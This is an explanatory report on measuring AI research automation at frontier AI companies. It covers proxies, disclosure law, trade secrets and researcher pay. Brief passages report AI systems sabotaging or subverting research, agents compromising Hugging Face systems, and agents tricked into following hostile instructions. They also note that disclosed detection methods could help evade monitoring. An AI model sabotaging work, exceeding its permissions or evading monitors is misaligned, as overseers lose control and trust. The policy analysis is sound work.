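# Sensitive company data and the public measurement of AI research and development

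## What do outsiders want to know about AI research inside companies?

AI research, short for AI research and development, is all the work of creating and improving AI systems, including work on their safety and security. A handful of frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general models. These companies know their own plans, how many people do this research, what those people earn and how much of the work AI systems already do, but they publish only part of this information. Outsiders estimate the rest from proxies, which are observable substitutes for the missing information, such as LinkedIn profiles or job advertisements.

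The estimates matter more now that the companies are trying to automate AI research by using AI systems to carry out parts of it. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" by September. This system does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If AI systems help build better AI systems faster, those better systems may speed up the work further. Forecasters call the runaway version of this an intelligence explosion.

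### What the research consists of

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which proposes ways to track automation, divides AI research into four activities: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. She assembles the data, writes the code and trains a small model while watching for failures. She then studies the results to decide whether the idea deserves a larger test, and usually goes on to another experiment.

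These activities take very different amounts of time. In 2024, David Owen interviewed eight AI researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. They described planning and forming hypotheses as vital but fairly quick. Coding and debugging took much longer, even for senior people, one of whom had spent at least a month implementing variants of a single technique. So an AI system that only wrote code could take over a large part of a researcher's hours without affecting the choice of what to study.

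Four activities are too coarse for tracking a change like that. Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the US economy by their tasks. Its closest entry to an AI researcher begins with analyzing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything a programmer does. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, therefore made a list for frontier AI companies in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). It has more than sixty tasks in six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. For example, one task is watching a training run for problems, and another is writing a memo of key findings.

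Each task has a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A 0 means nobody uses AI for the task, a 2 means AI gives real help while a person still leads most of the work, a 4 means AI completes most of the task from a high-level request under supervision, and a 5 means AI needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI rated the tasks using its own judgment and built the list from published literature and brainstorming, so the scale is better as a shared vocabulary than as a measurement. Epoch AI also concedes that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like today's human research, which the list would miss.

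All this work uses two main inputs, skilled labor and computing power, or "compute". Researchers need compute both to train models and to try out ideas. Each input can partly replace the other. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers suggested that abundant AI labor could get more out of limited compute by catching subtle bugs, stopping bad experiments early and testing ideas at smaller scale. Their guesses for the overall pace of progress ranged from 2 to 20 times faster, which shows how uncertain they were. Some expected only a small effect from better experiments.

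### The four quantities

Outsiders mostly want to know how many people do the research, what they cost, what they work on, and how much of the work AI now does.

Two honest counts of a company's AI research staff could differ a lot just because they include different people. Chan and colleagues would leave out staff who build products on top of existing models, as well as business, legal and marketing staff. In its own statistics, OpenAI calls any member of its research organization a "researcher", including those who build infrastructure or manage projects.

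Labor costs consist of salaries and shares in the company. They matter because labor and compute are paid for from the same budget. Outsiders also want to know what subjects people work on (a new model, a safety method, a chip) and what activities they do, since someone who used to write code may now spend the day checking code that an AI system wrote.

AI's share of the work is the hardest of the four to define, because it could mean a share of code, hours, tasks or decisions, and these shares can differ widely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase in May, but it also describes large remaining gaps in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue.

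An analyst in a legislature's research office might want to know whether a certain company needs fewer researchers because AI does their work. To answer that, the analyst would need to know how the number of researchers has changed, what work AI has taken over, and whether AI caused the change.

### Who wants the answers

Forecasters want direct measurements of AI research inside companies so they can estimate when AI could do that research without people. Without them, they extend trends in things they can measure. Some extrapolate the compute that goes into models. Others use the "time horizon" metric from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Epoch AI calls the danger of relying on what is easy to measure "streetlighting". Forecasters still have to guess how much compute, or what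 task length, corresponds to the ability of a top researcher.

Regulators have more immediate decisions to make about what companies must report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement, and at what level of automation stricter rules should begin. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A government with such tools would still need a way to tell when slowing development had become necessary.

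Safety researchers ask whether people can still check the work. If AI produces more code and experiments while fewer people review them, mistakes and deliberate sabotage by an AI system may go unnoticed. A review by METR (2026) of an Anthropic risk report shows how much these researchers rely on company data. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of its own staff, that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR judged the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that the summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field, though the strength of that second reason depends on how complete the public record is.

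Investors want to know what the AI labor costs and what it yields. The investor Tunguz highlighted OpenAI figures showing that the median researcher's daily use of AI rose from $14 in late March 2026 to more than $600 by mid-August. The heaviest tenth of users exceeded $7,000 a day, or roughly $2.5 million a year. OpenAI calculated these amounts at the prices it charges customers, so they do not show its own costs. Its headline figure of 3.1 AI workdays for every human workday measures how long the AI systems ran. Tunguz wondered whether the gain simply reflected a machine working 24 hours a day while a person works eight.

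### Why benchmark scores do not answer these questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and companies freely publish their AI systems' scores. These scores have risen very fast. Anthropic notes that on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, AI systems went from about 20% to near the maximum in fifteen months. But Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies.

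The main problem is that a score describes only the model, and the four quantities are facts about the company using it. The score would be the same whether a company used the model to draft emails or to run most of its experiments. The score may also arrive late. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

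Benchmarks also favor tasks that a computer can grade, and a computer can't grade the choice of a research question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used human graders instead. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, gave each to an AI agent (a system that works through a long task on its own) with six days and $3,000 of model use, and asked the papers' original authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the research questions, and the authors gave overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. When reviewers complained of a weak design, the agents tended to add caveats instead of changing course. A benchmark of engineering tasks would not have revealed these failures. Two papers are a small sample and the graders knew that an AI had done the work, but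 a different model failed in much the same ways when one of the tests was repeated.

Even within engineering, a good benchmark score can mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which an AI agent wrote working code, but people had to put significant effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. Benchmarks can therefore show that AI might be able to replace some of a researcher's work, but an analyst needs other sources to find out whether it has done so at this company.

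### How the data get out

Some data reach the public because the law requires it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of frontier models to publish, with redactions where necessary, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice must include the ability to automate AI research among the risks they assess, and must tell the European AI Office how they use a model to develop other models. Delaney and colleagues observe that companies keep wide discretion over what these reports contain. The provisions are also about risk, so a company could comply fully without stating how many researchers it employs. Separately, company law requires a firm to publish financial accounts and a prospectus before it sells shares to the public.

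Companies also disclose some information voluntarily, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026 when they described how their own staff use AI. Certain figures become public only this way. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's six categories and found growth in all of them, though high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. However, the company chooses what to measure and when to publish, and it can stop publishing. OpenAI itself argues that the law should require companies to track their progress publicly.

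Other data are by-products of ordinary business, such as employees' online profiles and companies' job advertisements. Nobody produces these to inform the public about automation, so they are poorly suited to that purpose and harder to adapt to it.

The last way outsiders can get information is through documents leaked to reporters or disclosed in lawsuits. These can be far more candid than what a company would publish. But they are incomplete, because leakers and litigants choose them for reasons that have little to do with measurement, and they may be years old by the time they become public.

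### What makes a good proxy

Outsiders nearly always end up with a proxy for the hidden quantity, whatever route they take. A good proxy has a stable relation to that quantity, so that when one doubles, the other changes predictably. Its errors are known, at least in direction and rough size, and nobody who can influence it gains by distorting it.

Anthropic reports that the code each engineer added per day held steady from 2021 to 2024 and then climbed. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much per day as in 2024. The volume of code may have been a rough guide to effort when people typed it, but that changed once AI wrote most of the code. This happened just when outsiders wanted to use the measure. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, though by an unknown amount. In a poll of 130 of its research staff,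 the median answer was a fourfold gain in output, and Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

Anthropic says it does not reward employees for lines of code. If it began to, the incentive would distort the count and soon make it even less informative. Benchmarks already have this problem. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that any task precise enough to serve as a benchmark is precise enough for a developer to optimize for. A company might also exaggerate its automation to impress customers or play it down to avoid regulation. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) uses the term "proxy displacement" for treating a convenient metric as a valid measure of something complex without evidence that it is one.

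A company's total staff is the easiest number for an analyst to find, but it can hide a fall in the number of researchers. Suppose a company grew from 2,000 people to 3,000 in a year, with nearly all the new people selling the product or helping customers use it, while its researchers fell from 600 to 540. An analyst who looked only at total staff might conclude that AI was not replacing anyone, even though the research staff had shrunk by a tenth. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. *The Evolving AI Workforce* (2025), a study of 19 AI companies, found a marked shift toward sales, operations and strategy roles. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that sales-related jobs had become the largest category of openings at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

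Counting only researchers is better, but a fall or rise in the count would still be ambiguous. The 60 missing researchers may have left for a competitor, or the company may have dropped a project. A company might also hire more researchers because of AI. Chan and colleagues expect human labor to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes each person more productive while some of the work, such as setting the direction of research, still needs a human. To tell these cases apart, the analyst would have to know what work the remaining 540 people do, which a headcount doesn't show.

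## Why do companies keep some of this information secret?

Companies already hold many of the figures that outsiders are trying to estimate. Human resources departments record staff by role and pay, and accountants record research spending separately for budgets and taxes. Companies probably also track compute carefully, because it is expensive and large training runs need months of planning. For these reasons, Chan and colleagues think several of their proposed measures of automation would be fairly easy to report. The larger obstacle to reporting them is that companies consider the figures sensitive.

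The paper came from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, in March 2026. It proposes 14 metrics in four groups: experiments on AI systems, surveys of staff, records of daily operations, and facts about the organization. For each metric, the paper discusses what it would show, how hard it would be to collect, how it could mislead, and how sensitive it is.

### The sensitivity ratings

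The table lists the metrics from least to most sensitive and summarizes the paper's reasons. OKRs (objectives and key results) are a company's internal goals and the measures of whether it has met them.

| What the metric tracks | Sensitivity | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on tests of research tasks | Low | Companies with strong results will probably publish them to attract customers and staff |
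| Staff views on how much AI helps them | Low | The answers are subjective and tell competitors little |
| AI alone compared with people and with mixed teams | Low to moderate | A win for mixed teams could undermine the marketing of AI agents, and a win for AI alone could raise fears about jobs or loss of control |
| Tests of whether oversight catches sabotage by AI | Low to moderate | Detailed results could reveal specific ways to attack |
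| Tests for deception, sabotage and similar behavior | Low to moderate | Several companies already publish results, but bad ones would reflect poorly on their products |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Low to moderate | Leaders may want to advertise it, while laggards may not want to reveal their position |
| How researchers spend their time | Low to moderate | Fine detail could reveal priorities or weaknesses, and tracking raises privacy concerns |
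| Compute as a share of research spending (capital share) | Moderate | It shows the basic structure of spending, but no techniques or capabilities |
| Defects in AI-generated work | Moderate to high | It could reveal poor oversight and raise safety concerns |
| Incidents in which AI tried to subvert research | Moderate to high | It could reduce confidence in products and reveal vulnerabilities |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Pay data could bring criticism and friction among staff, and OKRs could reveal strategy |
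| What AI may do with or without human approval | Moderate to high | It could reveal security practices and vulnerabilities |
| How compute is divided among activities | High | It reveals resources relative to competitors, and research productivity |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | High | It probably reveals strategy and how the company makes decisions |

These ratings are judgments by Chan and colleagues, who give a few sentences of reasoning for each one and don't estimate how much disclosure would harm a company. Some later events fit the ratings, such as Anthropic's decision to publish a poll of its research staff. OpenAI's decision to publish the value of its researchers' daily AI use fits less well, because it partly reveals how the company uses compute internally, and the division of compute is in the most sensitive class. Publishing this was probably safe for OpenAI because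 figures per researcher don't reveal its total compute.

The least sensitive metrics also tend to be the least informative, partly because data that contain little information, such as a survey of opinions, are of little use to competitors. Data on how researchers spend their time are an exception. Chan and colleagues think it would be strong evidence of automation if researchers spent less time on coding and experiments and more on directing and checking AI, yet they rate the sensitivity of these data as only low to moderate. In the earlier example of a company that went from 600 researchers to 540, time records would show what the remaining 540 now do. But a company would first have to build or buy tracking software and deal with its employees' privacy concerns, so the data may not exist yet.

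### Four kinds of harm

Publishing a figure can help competitors, help attackers, harm employees' privacy and their relations with each other, or expose the company to criticism or regulation. The table includes all four reasons, often mixed together, and a single rating doesn't show who would be harmed. The four reasons are worth separating because the public gains little from helping thieves or embarrassing individual employees, whereas informed criticism and regulation are among the main purposes of disclosure.

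Chan and colleagues worry that disclosing pay could draw public criticism and cause awkwardness between coworkers who discover what the others earn. It would probably also help competitors, since a rival who knew a researcher's exact salary would know how much to offer. These harms come mostly from figures for individuals or small teams. The total wage bill of a company with thousands of employees doesn't reveal any one person's pay and would be of little use to a recruiter or an attacker.

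OKRs are sensitive mainly because of competitors. Suppose a company's goal for the quarter was to match last year's best model at a tenth of the training cost, using mostly AI-generated data. A rival who read this would learn that the company thinks it's possible and roughly when it hopes to succeed, which is useful even without knowing the method. The harm fades once the company has released the model or dropped the project. An attacker might also use a company's OKRs to decide which project to steal from, and critics might notice a missed safety goal. OKRs can also become a privacy problem if completed ones are used as a measure of researchers' performance, as Chan and colleagues suggest.

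Competitors can already see how well a company's model performs. If they also knew how much compute went into it, they could work out how much performance the company gets from each unit of compute and whether their own methods are behind. Attackers would gain little from the compute totals, and employees' privacy would suffer only if the company broke the figures down by person.

Disclosing compute figures could also lead to regulation or criticism. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so publishing a model's total would show whether the law covers it. Critics could use the figures to estimate electricity use. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that disclose none of the key information about their environmental impact.

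Records of incidents raise two of the concerns at once. The record that Chan and colleagues propose would include how the company detected each attempt at subversion, which would be useful to anyone trying to avoid detection. Critics could also use the record against the company. In July, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* that experts suspected OpenAI had already crossed its own internal red lines. The incident reports that California receives are exempt from its public records law. The legislature's stated reason is that publishing them could endanger the public or hamper the handling of an incident, and it doesn't mention companies' reputations.

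A list of what AI systems may do without approval would be most useful to attackers. Someone who had tricked a coding agent into following hostile instructions could use the list to find out which of its actions nobody reviews. After AI agents compromised parts of the production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the lawyer Nealon advised companies in *Protecting Trade Secrets When AI Agents Go Rogue* to examine their agents' permissions carefully. Competitors could also learn from the list how far a company trusts its agents. If it showed that agents could start large training runs on their own, regulators might well require human approval.

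### How detail changes sensitivity

Chan and colleagues' full list would give the default level of human review for each kind of action, such as changing production code, starting a training run or opening sensitive data, along with notable exceptions. They think a high-level summary, such as "AI systems cannot autonomously modify production code", would probably be less sensitive. An attacker could search the full list for gaps but would learn very little from that summary.

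Their other example of a summary is that AI systems can commit code to any repository on their own. This is just as short, but an attacker could use it to choose a target, and it would probably alarm a regulator. A short summary therefore protects a company only if it doesn't describe a weakness. It gives even less protection against criticism, because one damaging sentence is easier to report than a long table.

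SB 53 already requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they approach protecting the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model. A developer can presumably meet this requirement by describing its access controls and monitoring without naming the staff who have access or the faults it hasn't fixed. It can also redact details where necessary to protect its cybersecurity. The law therefore allows developers to withhold sensitive details about their security but still requires a general description, and a company could treat its AI permissions the same way.

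A summary is much less informative than the full list, though. An analyst who saw the full list every quarter would notice when agents gained permission to start training runs, but a summary that mentioned only production code would not reveal that change. Even the full list would show only formal permissions. Chan and colleagues warn that a company might grant exceptions easily, or that people might approve requests without checking them carefully.

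The same trade-off applies to other metrics. An overall rate of detected sabotage is safer to publish than a breakdown by type of attack, and an industry-wide figure for compute efficiency is safer than one for each company, but these combined figures don't show readers where a weakness is or which company has it.

### What counts as a trade secret

Companies can often call such information a trade secret. Under the federal definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), a trade secret can be any form of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information, including plans and procedures. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because other people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

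Until 2016, the second condition referred to what "the public" knew. It now refers to people who could profit from the information, who in this field are mostly rivals. If rivals generally knew a company's compute budget, the figure might not qualify even if the public had never seen it.

OKRs and the division of compute probably fit the definition best, because competitors could profit from both and can't easily discover either. Pay is less clear, because recruiters would value exact figures but employees know their own pay and may tell others. Total headcount is a weak candidate, since anyone can count LinkedIn profiles. An exact breakdown by team might qualify.

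For incident records and permission lists, the answer may depend on which part a company wants to protect. A rival building its own monitoring system could benefit from knowing how a company's monitor caught an AI system sabotaging an experiment. But keeping the sabotage itself secret is valuable to the company mainly because disclosure would hurt its reputation, and it's doubtful that this is the kind of value the definition requires.

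The law also allows many kinds of outside estimates. Improper means of learning a secret include theft, bribery and persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering, independent derivation or other lawful methods. An analyst who estimates a company's headcount from public profiles hasn't misappropriated anything, however accurate the estimate is. Employees have less freedom. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined* explains that even facts an employee memorized at work may be trade secrets if they meet the definition.

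The requirement to take reasonable measures to protect trade secrets gives companies a reason to withhold information even when publishing it would do little damage. Once a company has published a figure, it can't claim that figure as a secret, and a company that is careless with its internal data may struggle to sue over it later. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* think AI companies have turned to trade secret lawsuits because competition for engineers is fierce and other intellectual property laws protect AI technology poorly.

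A current court case tests these ideas, though on training data rather than staff or compute. A California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the judge accepted in March 2026 that datasets could in principle be trade secrets but refused to suspend the law. xAI had argued too generally, without claiming that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned its data in a distinctive way.

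Before the ruling, Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, pointed out that the trade secret claim depends on how much detail the law requires. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted general summaries. If California accepts those, xAI will struggle to show that complying means giving up anything valuable. The federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026 and had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* A company that wanted to protect its headcount or compute figures on the same grounds would probably also have to explain what makes them special and who would profit from knowing them.

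### Secrecy and embarrassment

Critics argue that secrecy also lets companies avoid scrutiny. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting California, describes large technology companies as gatekeepers of information about how their AI systems work and affect the public. In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), the Center for AI and Digital Policy says the best safeguard against models that help people make chemical or biological weapons is probably to remove certain data from their training, but outsiders can't tell whether a company has done so.

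The reasons Chan and colleagues give for their ratings partly support the critics. They base several ratings at least partly on what the public might think of, for example, defects in AI-generated work. They also expect companies to publish strong benchmark results and perhaps omit weak ones. A company that publishes a figure in good years and withholds it in bad ones is probably not doing so for fear of competitors or attackers, who could often learn as much from the good figure.

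SB 53 lets developers redact only what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, so avoiding embarrassment is not a valid reason. They have to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original text for five years. California's rules of evidence similarly let the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it only if this will not "tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice". The self-driving car company Waymo successfully defended its redactions in a dispute over public records by explaining in detail why they were necessary, according to *Superior Court Decision Provides Roadmap for Protecting Trade Secret Information*.

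Redaction rules do little to reveal evidence that a company never puts in a document. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's risk report contained no specific redactions that the company wanted METR to comment on. But the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Someone reading only the published report couldn't check that evidence, even if nothing were blacked out.

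Companies say the information has commercial value, as xAI did in its lawsuit. They can also point to what they publish voluntarily, such as Anthropic's figures on AI's role in its own research. They can fairly argue, too, that bad publicity can be undeserved. A company that monitors its AI systems closely will record more sabotage attempts than one that barely monitors them, so a public ranking by number of incidents could make the more careful company look worse. But the company could address this by publishing how thoroughly it monitors alongside the count, so this concern is a much weaker reason to publish neither.

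### Less disclosure since 2024

Chan and colleagues report that many frontier AI companies stopped disclosing their pre-training compute in 2024. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large body of data. The European Union's AI Act still requires some disclosure for the systems it covers. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, part of a 2026 annual review of AI, finds that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also no longer disclose the parameter count, dataset size or training duration for several of the most resource-intensive models.

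Outsiders need these details to calculate compute. A common rule of thumb for language models is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. By this rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The other usual method multiplies the number of chips by the speed they achieve and the length of the training run. Outsiders can only guess at the answer if they don't know the parameter count and dataset size for the first method, or the length of the training run for the second.

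A broader measure also shows a decline. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 3 Responsible AI* (2026), the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40 in 2025. The index changed its criteria and its set of companies in 2025, so those changes may explain part of the fall.

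Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that among the six companies scored in all three years, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to fifth and sixth in 2025, while AI21 Labs and Anthropic rose to first and second. OpenAI and Anthropic face similar competitors and attackers, so their change of places suggests that disclosure depends partly on company policy, not only on how dangerous the information would be in the wrong hands.

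OpenAI has reportedly become more secretive internally too. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (July 2025) describes stricter controls on sensitive information and closer vetting of staff. These changes reportedly accelerated after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that it was accused of training on OpenAI's output. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* adds that OpenAI introduced biometric access controls and kept internal systems offline unless someone had explicitly approved a connection.

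Both accounts rely on the same Financial Times report, which cited unnamed people close to OpenAI, so they don't confirm each other. OpenAI confirmed only that it was investing heavily in security and privacy, and said it was not responding to any specific breach, according to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*.

Lawsuits may be a poor substitute for such precautions. In June 2026, a federal judge dismissed xAI's trade secret case against OpenAI. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reported that the judge found xAI had not made a plausible case that OpenAI knew it was receiving or using secrets from former xAI employees. A company that can't count on winning such a case has good reason to limit what each employee knows.

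OpenAI reportedly uses "information tenting", which gives employees access only to projects they are cleared for. While the company was developing its o1 model, for example, people working on the model could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. This makes former employees and leakers less useful as sources on the company as a whole, because they may know one project very well but not know how many people or chips another team has.

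## What can be learned about researchers' pay?

Employees know their own salaries and can tell other people, even if they know nothing about their colleagues' projects. Governments also make employers disclose some pay figures in job advertisements, visa filings and company accounts. Outsiders can therefore find out more about pay at frontier AI companies than about the companies' goals or compute. But most public pay figures cover only base salary, and researchers may receive much more in shares than in salary.

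### What pay data would measure

Average pay multiplied by the number of researchers gives the labor cost of AI research. Analysts need that cost to calculate the capital share, which is compute's share of research spending. Suppose the invented company with 540 researchers spends $2 billion a year on research compute. If each researcher costs $300,000, labor comes to $162 million and the capital share is about 93%. If each costs $1 million, labor comes to $540 million and the capital share is about 79%. Chan and colleagues expect the capital share to rise as AI takes over work from people, so an analyst who got pay this wrong could badly misjudge how much of the work had been automated.

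Pay also shows which skills are scarce. If research scientists' pay rose much faster than programmers', for example, AI might be doing some of the programming but not choosing what to study.

Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how widely researchers' performance varies. AI tools might greatly increase the output of people who use them well and do little for everyone else. This would widen the gap between the best researchers and the rest, and the gap could keep widening as the tools improved. Nobody has a good direct measure of a researcher's performance, so they list possible proxies: salaries, completed OKRs (objectives and key results), the number of code changes a person submits, and the compute available to them.

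Salaries are a weak proxy for researchers' performance because they also depend on many other things. After Meta hired people away from OpenAI in 2025, OpenAI said it was "recalibrating" pay, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make*. A raise given for this reason is not evidence that a researcher became better at the job. Equal pay can also hide differences. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, reports that Anthropic pays all of its founders the same as a matter of policy. The seven include the chief executive, chief science officer and chief compute officer.

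A researcher's pay can depend more on when they joined a company than on anything they have done since. Imagine two equally good researchers who each earn a base salary of $300,000. Each also receives a fixed number of shares every year, worth $700,000 at the price on the day they joined. The one who joined just before the share price quadrupled now earns $3.1 million a year, while the one who joined just after earns $1 million. A source that lists only base salaries would capture about 10% of the first researcher's pay and 30% of the second's, so an analyst can't estimate total pay by multiplying every base salary by the same number.

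### Base salaries in job advertisements and visa filings

California requires employers with at least 15 staff to state a pay range when they advertise a job, and New York State requires the same of employers with at least four. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so their advertisements are a steady source of recent figures. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) found Anthropic offering base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, a senior grade. Axios' *Help wanted* found OpenAI offering $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher on biological and chemical risks, and Anthropic offering in the mid- to upper-$200,000s for analysts who would help prevent misuse of its models.

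Neither state makes employers include shares or bonuses in the range. The ranges are also wide, with the top of OpenAI's about 50% above the bottom. An advertisement gives the pay a company expects to offer a new employee, which may differ from what the successful candidate accepts and from what people already in the job earn. Advertisements are more useful for seeing whether offers for a particular job are rising, as long as the company doesn't redefine the job in the meantime.

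Visa filings come closer to what companies pay. Before hiring someone on an H-1B visa, the main US visa for skilled foreign workers, an employer must send the Department of Labor a labor condition application. The application states the job title, place of work and base wage, and the department publishes the data. H1B Salary Data's *Member of Technical Staff (Research & AI Systems Engineer) at OpenAI OpCo* reproduces one that OpenAI filed in June 2025. It lists a base salary of $400,000, with a range up to $600,000, so an analyst who recorded only the first number might understate the person's base salary by as much as a third.

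The same filing lists a "prevailing wage" of $179,837, meaning the usual pay for that kind of work in the area. Ellis' *OpenAI OpCo, LLC H1B Salaries* explains that an employer must pay this or its own actual wage for the job, whichever is higher. The prevailing wage is therefore only a legal minimum, and OpenAI was offering more than twice as much.

Ellis also summarizes OpenAI's 2026 filings as of August. The median base salary was $360,000 for 188 research scientist positions and $255,000 for 411 software engineer positions. Research scientists' salaries ranged from about $178,000 to $685,000. Anthropic appears to pay similar amounts. Nguyen (2025), in *What top US tech firms pay their employees*, found that Anthropic's filings listed salaries of up to $690,000 for research engineers.

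These filings are probably the best public evidence of how widely pay varies within one job title, which is close to what Chan and colleagues want to know. However, some of the variation must come from seniority, which the title "research scientist" doesn't reveal. The filings also leave out US citizens, permanent residents, and foreigners on other visas. The O-1 visa, for people of "extraordinary ability", needs no labor condition application, so some of the most sought-after researchers may be missing.

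The number of positions is not a count of employees either. One application can cover several positions, and companies file new applications when they renew a visa or move a worker to another city.

### Shares and total pay

Company accounts can show how much pay base salaries leave out. OpenAI's British subsidiary employed an average of 110 people in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, or about £2.3 million each (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). About two thirds of this, £168 million, was shares, and £87 million was salaries, according to *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian story.

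The average roughly doubled in a year, from £1.1 million in 2024. Over the same year, the base salaries in OpenAI's US visa filings fell by 3.3%, to a median of $310,000, according to H1B Salary Data's *OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. The two figures cover different people in different countries, and the mix of jobs may have changed in both. Still, the visa filings alone gave no sign that pay was rising so fast anywhere in the company.

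The salary figure in the British accounts comes to about £790,000 per person, or more than $1 million. That is well above the highest base salary in the US filings, so it probably includes bonuses or other cash payments. The average also covers the office's sales, marketing and government affairs staff, while the highest pay reportedly goes to researchers. A typical researcher there could earn more than £2.3 million, or much less if a few very highly paid researchers pull up the average.

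Anthropic's prospectus gives an average cost for all employees, not for researchers alone. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that the average employee cost $106,920 a month in the third quarter of 2026, or nearly $1.3 million a year.

Outsiders can't do the same calculation for Google DeepMind, even though its British company also publishes accounts. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that other parts of Google's parent company, Alphabet, formally employ the staff and charge DeepMind for them. The accounts for 2019 to 2024 therefore give the charge, which was £1.01 billion in 2024, but not the average number of employees. The 2024 charge would work out to about £500,000 per person for 2,000 people, or about £250,000 for 4,000.

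British law also requires employers with at least 250 staff to publish the gap between men's and women's average pay. Google publishes this gap for its British staff, but as a percentage of men's pay, which doesn't show how much either group earns. OpenAI's subsidiary had an average of 110 employees in 2025, too few for the rule to apply.

A prospectus discloses individual pay, but only for a few executives. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Amodei made US$18 million last year* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, received $18 million in 2025 and that its president, Daniela Amodei, received $16.4 million. The chief financial officer's figure was only $720,250, but that excludes the options to buy 1.4 million shares he received when he joined in 2024. Gerut notes that the other five founders, including the chief science officer, don't appear in the pay tables.

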